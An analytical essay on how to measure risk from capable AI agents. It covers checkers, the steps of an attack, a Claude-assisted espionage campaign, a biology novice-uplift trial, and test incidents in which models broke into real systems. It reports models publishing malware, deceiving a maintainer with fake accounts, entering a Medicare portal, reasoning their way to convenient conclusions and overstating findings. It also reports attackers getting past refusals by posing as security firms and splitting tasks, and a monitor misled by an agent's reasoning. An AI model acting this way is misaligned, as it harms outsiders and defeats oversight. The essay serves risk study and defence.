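More attempts are useful only if someone can find the one that worked. If a share p of attempts succeed, and a checker accepts a share t of good results and a share f of bad ones, then the share of accepted results that are good is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). This share does not depend on the number of attempts, so running the agent more often produces more good results but does not make them easier to tell from the bad ones.

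Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good results and 1% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, 97% of the accepted results are good. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only about 8% are good, and someone has to separate them from the bad ones. An agent that rarely succeeds therefore needs a much better checker than an agent that often succeeds. A test like Heelan's, which accepts almost no false successes, makes even very rare successes usable.

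Freelance work has no such test. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried was far too lenient with GPT-5.5. Even if the judge passed every good project, only about a third of the work it passed would have satisfied a client. If the agent tried each project ten times, the client would have more submissions to check, and many projects would still be too difficult for the agent.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a reliable check helps. They let models submit up to 999 answers to each question, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated answers added 25.2 percentage points to the success rate with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The 9.3-point gain overstates how well the models did without feedback, because a run counted as a success if any answer was right, even if the model later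 replaced it with a wrong one. Models often made such replacements on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

Feedback made no clear difference on TerminalBench, where agents work through a computer's command line, perhaps because they can run their own work and see what happens. McFadyen and colleagues also report a small pilot in which a separate model chose among the answers and recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. An imperfect checker is therefore useful, especially when the agent succeeds fairly often.

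Some security work lacks an automatic check too. A logic flaw, such as a login page that admits people without a password, causes no crash and breaks no rule that a standard tool can detect. The program follows its code, but the code does not do what its designers intended. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can validate memory flaws almost perfectly but not logic flaws. They nevertheless report that Mythos Preview found several ways to bypass logins completely.

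Better judgement can partly replace an automatic check. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Cloudflare knows how its systems should behave, though, so an outsider would find some of those bug reports harder to judge.

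In biology, checking whether a model's instructions work often requires a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes using two grading models to score model-written instructions for laboratory procedures from 1 to 10. People have carried out a selection of these instructions in a laboratory to see whether the scores are trustworthy. Testing a thousand sets of instructions this way would take a great deal of skilled work and material, whereas software can test a thousand exploits overnight.

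### Why the unevenness may last

The ease of checking also affects which skills models acquire. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Toner argues that this works very well when developers have a good signal of success, which is why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. She contrasts these with business strategy, where results may take years to appear, and with arranging children's summer camps, which is not intellectually demanding but is hard to define an exact reward for.

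Toner gives three other reasons to expect uneven abilities. First, some tasks require information that is hard to give to a model. A program's source code is already text, but a colleague of hers who manages research grants has to deal with awkward websites, outdated guidance and people who know how to get an exception. Second, some settings contain adversaries who try to make the model fail. Third, some work is physical or is done better in person.

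Exploit writing is on the favourable side of all four divisions. A program can check the result, the source code is often available, nobody interferes with work on a private copy, and all the work happens on a computer. An event planner's job is on the unfavourable side of at least two. Toner also expects developers to find some skills easy to scale up 100,000 times while others remain a struggle to use even once.

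Her account explains the general pattern better than it explains any one model. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill to general improvements, though one of these was in programming, where work can also be checked automatically. But developers could train a model on exploits directly. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so a model that always fails learns little from it. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts provides some successes, and developers could identify them with the same test attackers use, then train the next model to succeed more often.

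## What stands between a working exploit and serious harm?

A working exploit gets an attacker past one obstacle, but serious harm usually takes several more steps, and failure at any of them can end the attack. This is the best argument against alarm about a single dangerous skill. The argument is strong when an agent has to carry out the whole attack alone, but much weaker when a person or another program does the steps that the agent does badly.

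### The steps of an attack

An intrusion that causes serious damage usually involves most of these steps:

1. Choose a target and learn what systems it uses.
2. Get in, for example with an exploit, a stolen password or a deceptive email.
3. Move from the first computer to more valuable ones.
4. Stay unnoticed for long enough to finish.
5. Copy data, steal money or disrupt the system.
6. Make use of the result, for example by selling the data or demanding a ransom.

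Exploit benchmarks test part of the second step, often in easier conditions than a real attacker would face. In ExploitGym, for example, standard defences stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits. Cyber ranges also test movement between computers, but agents in AISI's 32-step simulated attack faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Neither kind of test requires an agent to pick a worthwhile target or turn stolen data into money. Some of these gaps are unavoidable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises.

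Many attackers do not need an exploit. According to Tenable (2026), Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that exploited flaws were the most common way in, but that only 31% of breaches began with one. An agent that writes better exploits makes only that route easier.

### Multiplying the steps

Let p₁ be the chance that the first step succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first did, and so on. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The p^n formula for compounding errors is the special case in which every step has the same chance p of succeeding. A product of probabilities can never be larger than the smallest of them, so the whole attack is at most as likely to succeed as its hardest step.

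Here is an example with invented numbers. The last column assumes that the person or the AI does each step, depending on which is better at it. This is Coey's rule for partnerships between people and AI.

| Step | Agent alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Use it on the real target | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the valuable systems | 30% | 70% | 70% |
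| Stay unnoticed | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Take something and profit from it | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| **Whole attack** | **0.7%** | **1.2%** | **21%** |

The agent writes exploits very well, but its attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. Making its exploits perfect would barely help, because it would still usually fail at the later steps. Doubling its chance of evading detection would double its overall chance of success. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion is therefore reassuring about what Astra could do alone.

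Astra working with a skilled criminal is a greater concern. In the table, neither succeeds much more than 1% of the time alone, but together they succeed 21% of the time. The agent's 46% average across the five steps has almost no bearing on that result. If the agent scored zero on everything except exploits, its average would fall to 18%, but the partnership would still succeed 21% of the time.

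Musheno describes the same idea as a ladder. A state, a criminal group or a novice already has some of the rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI adds others. The danger depends on which rungs are still missing, so a model that is harmless when one person uses it can be decisive for another.

The table favors the partnership by assuming that the person can tell when the agent's work is good and can take over without losing anything. An expert may come close to this, but a beginner often will not.

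### A spying campaign with human supervision

The clearest real example of such a partnership is a campaign Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

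Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through data. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to begin an attack and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

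The group also provided things Claude lacked. The group got around Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source programs, including network scanners and password crackers. The group's own software connected these tools to Claude and kept track of each attack.

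Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. If that means five, the success rate was about 17%, close to the share of freelance projects that Fable 5 completed. A freelancer with that record would soon run out of work, but a spy agency can be pleased with it because the agency keeps whatever it steals from the successful intrusions. Anthropic confirmed that the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

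Unreliability did hamper the campaign. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of the checks would have been easy, such as trying a password to see if it works. Judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes more time and knowledge.

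Anthropic does not explain why most of the intrusions failed, so it is unclear how many failed because of false findings. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. If the operators did a lot of work elsewhere, the AI's true share was below 80–90%.

The campaign ended because Anthropic eventually noticed its sustained activity and banned the accounts. Such monitoring is an extra obstacle for attackers who rely on a company's model, but not for someone who runs an open model on a private computer.

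### How representative is the campaign?

Jiwon Lim argues in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that such autonomous campaigns are still rare, and that AI mostly makes existing attack methods faster and cheaper. Lim considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. One capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to refine exploits and examine hundreds of servers, but directed every stage personally. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator had begun a live attack 40 minutes later.

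The Mexican case supports Lim's claim that people remain central, because the agents could not have breached the nine agencies unaided. But one person using them was enough. The need for a human operator limits the number of attackers much more than it limits what each of them can do.

The attacker's own skill matters too. Lim writes that less skilled criminals often cannot recognise mistakes in AI-written code, and that two families of ransomware share encryption flaws that came from the same AI tool. The security company CrowdStrike expects moderately resourced groups to gain the most. These groups are already fairly good at most of the steps in the table and know enough to check and use an agent's work, but previously lacked the staff to operate at a large scale.

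Lim sees hope for defenders in the same chain. Many of Mythos Preview's most powerful exploits combine several flaws, which gives defenders a chance to catch the attacker at each step. A company that separates its networks and limits what each account can do may be able to contain an intrusion it failed to prevent.

### Khlaaf, Marcus and other sceptics

The announcement of Mythos Preview divided people who were usually sceptical of AI companies. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic made it sound. He recommended an explanation by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity. He also quoted a friend in the field who did not doubt some of the results but wanted to know how Mythos had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

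Marcus nevertheless argued that an unreliable model can be harmful. He wrote that Mythos "may wreak havoc" even if it makes things up and is unreliable outside areas such as coding and mathematics. He noted that ChatGPT cannot reliably run a timer but has been implicated in delusions and suicides.

Khlaaf's scepticism is compatible with Marcus's warning, since one can doubt that Mythos is as skilled as Anthropic claims and still think that a narrow skill would be enough to do damage. The comparison with ChatGPT is weaker support for the warning, because a chatbot can harm a vulnerable user directly through conversation, whereas a cyberattack has to get through all the steps above.

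In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown only Mythos's successes and had not published how often it wrongly reported a flaw. They expected Mythos to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and medical devices, but warned that an attacker who knows that software well could supply the missing expertise.

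Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, went further. He saw no evidence that Mythos had significantly changed the situation, and suggested that it might be little more than Claude Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. Mythos Preview has since far outperformed Opus 4.6 at writing exploits in ExploitGym, which makes his suggestion hard to believe for that skill. ExploitGym cannot show whether real attackers are causing more harm, which requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

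### More flaws and more attacks

If a lack of exploits were the main thing holding attackers back, a flood of newly discovered flaws should soon lead to many more attacks. Figures from 2026 allow a partial test. Known flaws are listed in a public catalogue called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a separate count, had 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the flood to people searching for flaws with AI.

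VulnCheck reports that the share of flaws with evidence of real attacks has stayed at about 1.4%. If the total number of flaws doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and that share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would also double, from 700 to 1,400.

The actual increase is probably smaller, because the share has been steady only within 2026. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of catalogue entries rose by 45% over the same period.

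Applying the 1.4% share to the mid-November total gives about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) recorded in all of 2025. But a direct count suggests a lower figure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists of exploited flaws, had 674 for the first eight months of 2026, a pace that would give about 880 by mid-November. The number of exploited flaws per month therefore rose from 2025 by about 14% on the lower estimate and about 80% on the higher one.

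Zero Day Clock also warns against dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now add entries to the CVE catalogue, so it can grow even if software is no less secure. A falling share may partly reflect this change in record-keeping.

A shortage of exploits does not seem to hold most attackers back. VulnCheck tracked exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws added to the catalogue in 2025, but by the end of the year attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws, or roughly 480. More than nine in ten of the flaws with an exploit therefore had no known attacks. Much of the AI-generated exploit code did not work, which accounts for some of the gap. Attackers also have little reason to use a new exploit if the old ones still work.

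Flaws that AI helped to find have not been unusually dangerous so far. Garrity identified 1,061 of these flaws and found evidence that attackers had used 14 (1.3%), which is close to the rate for all flaws. He concluded that the impact of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest". However, his method could miss a lot of harm. It covers only flaws that someone reported, often so that the developer could fix them, so it would leave out a flaw that a criminal found with AI and kept secret. It also would not count an AI-written exploit for a flaw that a person had found. Garrity also cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public.

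The evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time between publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days, almost the same number as in the two previous years.

None of these figures measures damage. A single exploited flaw may let someone deface a small website or shut down a chain of hospitals, and it counts as one flaw in both cases. The newest evidence has the same limitation. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) reports on flaws in software that manages the health records of an estimated 200 million patients. Five of the flaws were added to the catalogue on 8 November. Attackers began exploiting them within 24 hours, and VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks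 over the next 23 days. The attackers stole passwords and installed software that would let them return.

VulnCheck recorded these attacks on decoy servers, so they show how quickly attackers acted but not how many clinics they harmed. The speed is worrying because defenders are slower. Tenable reports that the median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's latest study. A clinic that took 43 days to install the OpenEMR fixes would have been exposed for about six weeks after the attacks began.

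### Expert answers and novice hands

In biology, getting from knowledge to harm takes several steps of physical work, so the gap between a high test score and a harmful result should be wider than it is in computer security. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on such questions.

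A randomised trial tested whether models like these could help beginners do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The only teaching they received was on safety, plus a short course on using AI.

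The main outcome was success at three tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The group with AI did better at some steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. But only 12 people in the AI group assembled the DNA correctly. As the multiplicative model predicts, this weakest step limited the overall result, because at most 16% could have completed all three tasks even if everyone had grown cells perfectly.

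The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the group without AI and 40.4% of the group with it to succeed, but many fewer participants did. They estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are consistent with AI making success anywhere from much less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

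### Why the novices failed

Many people took the result as evidence that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. A later analysis attributes the result partly to the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks.

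Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for the DNA task, and the trial recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly. Many, however, had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original records implied.

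Choosing the pieces is a purely computational step, and AI had failed at it. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger benefit even if its participants were no more skilled.

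In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They distinguish basic techniques, which people can learn within weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years, and argue that the simplest paths to misuse require only the basic techniques. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be harder. But very few people in either group completed all three tasks in eight weeks, and the trial did not include obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory.

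Inexperienced people can also waste good advice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners did biology tasks that required only a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, but the models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. Coey's rule fails when the person cannot tell which of the model's answers to trust, which suggests that experts would gain more from AI than the novices in these trials did.

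Robots may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs of a task that involved programming a laboratory robot to handle liquids. Someone would still have to obtain the robot and the materials, but a beginner's lack of manual skill would matter less.

Later trials have not yet shown how much the newer models help in a laboratory. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small study in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

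Even a large benefit in the laboratory would not produce an equally large increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That would fit, for example, if novices limited by their laboratory skills account for a quarter of the current risk, because multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total.

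## What happens when a skilled agent misjudges its situation?

An agent that can break into computers does more damage if it often misjudges whose computers it may enter. Other people's systems stay safe when the break-in itself fails, so anyone who counts on an agent's unreliability for protection needs to know which of its abilities is unreliable.

The expected damage per task is q × s × L, where q is the chance that an agent decides to enter a system it has no right to enter, s is the chance that it gets in if it tries, and L is the average damage once it is inside. If q is 2% and s is 1%, the agent breaks into someone's system about once in 5,000 tasks. If its hacking improves until s is 50%, it does so once in 100 tasks, even though its judgement is no worse. To offset that improvement, it would have to misjudge fifty times less often.

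### Four tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In every case the model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge. The instructions did not list which systems were in scope. They said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. Anthropic had also switched off the cyberattack safeguards that its public models have.

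| Model | What went wrong | What it did to outsiders | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the real internet and called it a simulation | Published malicious software, then entered a security company's live database | The session ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It took a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
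| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it went looking for a replacement | Broke into a neighbouring system and copied files | It recognised a real company |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It knocked its own target offline | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |

The Opus 4.6 incident began with an ordinary mistake. The model gave its target a network address that another machine was already using, which made the challenge impossible. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it going. A more competent agent would have avoided the address mistake and had no reason to look elsewhere. The intrusion took no exceptional skill, because the model got administrator access with a password it found in a file.

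Mythos 5's incompetence delayed the harm. The model decided within its first 70 actions to publish malicious software but did not succeed until about action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between failing to register the accounts it needed. As when an agent develops an exploit in private, these failures had few consequences for the model, and it kept trying. An agent that was better at such tasks would have published sooner and had more time to do damage.

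Fifteen outside systems installed the software. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new software in isolation to inspect it. PyPI, the public repository where the model had published the software, removed it within an hour. Other people's precautions limited the damage more than the model's weaknesses did.

The first three incidents came from six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those that Anthropic first reviewed. Many of the reviewed runs presumably gave the model no reason to look beyond its target. When Anthropic later built simulated challenges whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. A low average rate of misbehaviour therefore doesn't rule out a high rate in particular situations, just as a low average score doesn't rule out a dangerous skill.

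### What the models could see

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. It retracted that in September, saying it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. By then, its researchers had replayed the incidents by restarting a model from a chosen point in its record, sometimes after changing the evidence available to it, and counting how often it continued.

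Mythos 5 could recognize signs of a real system. When separate copies of the model saw each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be such signs. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the system was real. In replays, researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs.

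A blunter message did work. When the researchers added a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. Reminders to stay within the task became less effective after a few turns. A reminder immediately before the next action stopped the model 90% of the time, compared with 40% when three of the model's own turns had followed the reminder.

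Opus 4.7 instead misjudged whether it had permission. When asked, it identified the company as real 89% of the time, but it also claimed 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of the remaining cases it only read data. A note from the operator cut the share to zero. Opus 4.7 had almost never considered whether it had permission, so better judgement on that question would probably have prevented the harm.

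The research model seemed the most careful. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it recognised a company's name. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying in July that recognising a real target and stopping unprompted was the behaviour it most wanted to see.

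The replays suggest that the stop was lucky. When restarted from the same moment and given up to ten more actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Reliability in the sense of consistency would have made this incident worse, because the model usually continued.

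### A stranger's software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, this time with deliberate internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

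In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. The attempt relied more on deceiving people than on exploiting software. It failed, but a more capable agent might have done more damage.

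The test conditions explain some of this. AISI told Cyber Daily that it had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers had also assumed they did not need to forbid the models from deceiving people. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome unsurprising, since AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards. Willison is right that nothing blocked the model, but that does not explain why it targeted a stranger.

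Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that decision for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

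With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model tested, was the exception, possibly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing it.

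These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt line stopped Mythos 5. The difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had seen and replayed only a few turns. AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's reminders became much less effective within three turns.

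### Newer models and practical obstacles

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's simulated challenges used a broader measure, which also counted acts such as faking an identity. Four models took both tests:

| Model | Severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
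|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was the worst model in both, and its successors did much better. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would respect its limits, in only 2% of AISI's runs. The newer Claude models suspected one much more often, which may partly explain why they behaved better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, however, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not carry over to real systems.

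The models that held back gave different reasons. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Sol and Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work, for example because they could not create an account. Low capability was the safeguard for those three models, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the three could attack more often where attacking is easier. Higher capability might also partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

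Mythos 5's training may partly explain its behaviour. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded it for accepting failure. It released another version, trained without those tasks, because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls omitting the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The result shows that the version people prefer to work with can be more dangerous, and suggests that developers can improve an agent's judgement without making it worse at hacking.

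### The Medicare portal

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, in its own simulations of software and data work with no hacking involved, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its working environment in 59% of runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%. Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 never did. Sonnet 4.6's result suggests that a model does not need exceptional hacking skill to be willing to overstep.

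Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that, according to officials, an OpenAI agent was doing health research in June when it entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in September that the agent had gained unauthorised access and opened both public and non-public files. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the portal holds non-sensitive statistics, such as spending data, and that Albanese said there was no evidence the agent had accessed personal information.

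EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June and that OpenAI notified the agency that runs it on 10 September, twelve weeks later. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company later apologised and set up an Australian task force.

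The direct damage seems to have been slight. But if the agency had not noticed the intrusion on its own, it had a weakness for those twelve weeks that a criminal could also have used.

It is unclear from the files the agent opened whether it mistook them for public ones, failed to notice a restriction or ignored one. In any of these cases, an agent with better judgement would have left the files alone, while a more skilled agent with the same judgement could have opened more. The agent needed some ability to get past a restriction, though perhaps very little if the portal was poorly protected. The case matters mainly because the task was ordinary. A human researcher who wanted unpublished figures would normally have asked for them.

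### Error or motive?

Better evidence changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did, which suggests that the model was not simply mistaken. The Claude models also don't seem to have wanted to cause harm. When Anthropic's researchers told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it quit within four turns in every replay from the point where it lost its target. Opus 4.6 had tried to quit without any such offer.

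Both findings are consistent with a drive to finish the task. Anthropic calls the result "biased reasoning". Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", and list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers also use such assistants. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

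These errors were consistent across runs, unlike the incoherent failures that some researchers expect from AI. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same real company, and the research model decided that the internet was fake in 75% of replays. When copies of an agent share a bias, running more of them repeats the error.

It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 knew that its actions could cause real harm. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tools produced text suggesting that the environment was real. These tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

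Anthropic judged its own four incidents to be serious but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. It also judged the AISI incident harshly. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes severe overreach and dishonesty. The fake accounts were a deliberate deception of outsiders, even if the purpose was only to solve the challenge.

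These findings come from very few cases, most of which arose when a model had an impossible hacking task and no safeguards. The replays have a flaw that is hard to remove, because a model that says during a replay that its surroundings are simulated is correct. Most of the evidence also comes from organisations investigating themselves. Anthropic examined its own models, AISI its own test and OpenAI its own agent. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, and AISI is giving METR access to its own incident records.

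An agent's misjudgement can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor, an AI model that checks an agent's finished work for sabotage or recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because it relied on the agent's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

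## What would a better measure of risk include, and who uses one?

A better measure of risk would start from the ways an agent could cause harm and estimate the damage from each. This requires information beyond a success rate, such as how many people would try to misuse the agent and how much damage its mistakes would do. The leading AI companies do part of this by testing for particular dangerous skills. European law starts from a much broader measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

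### Building the measure

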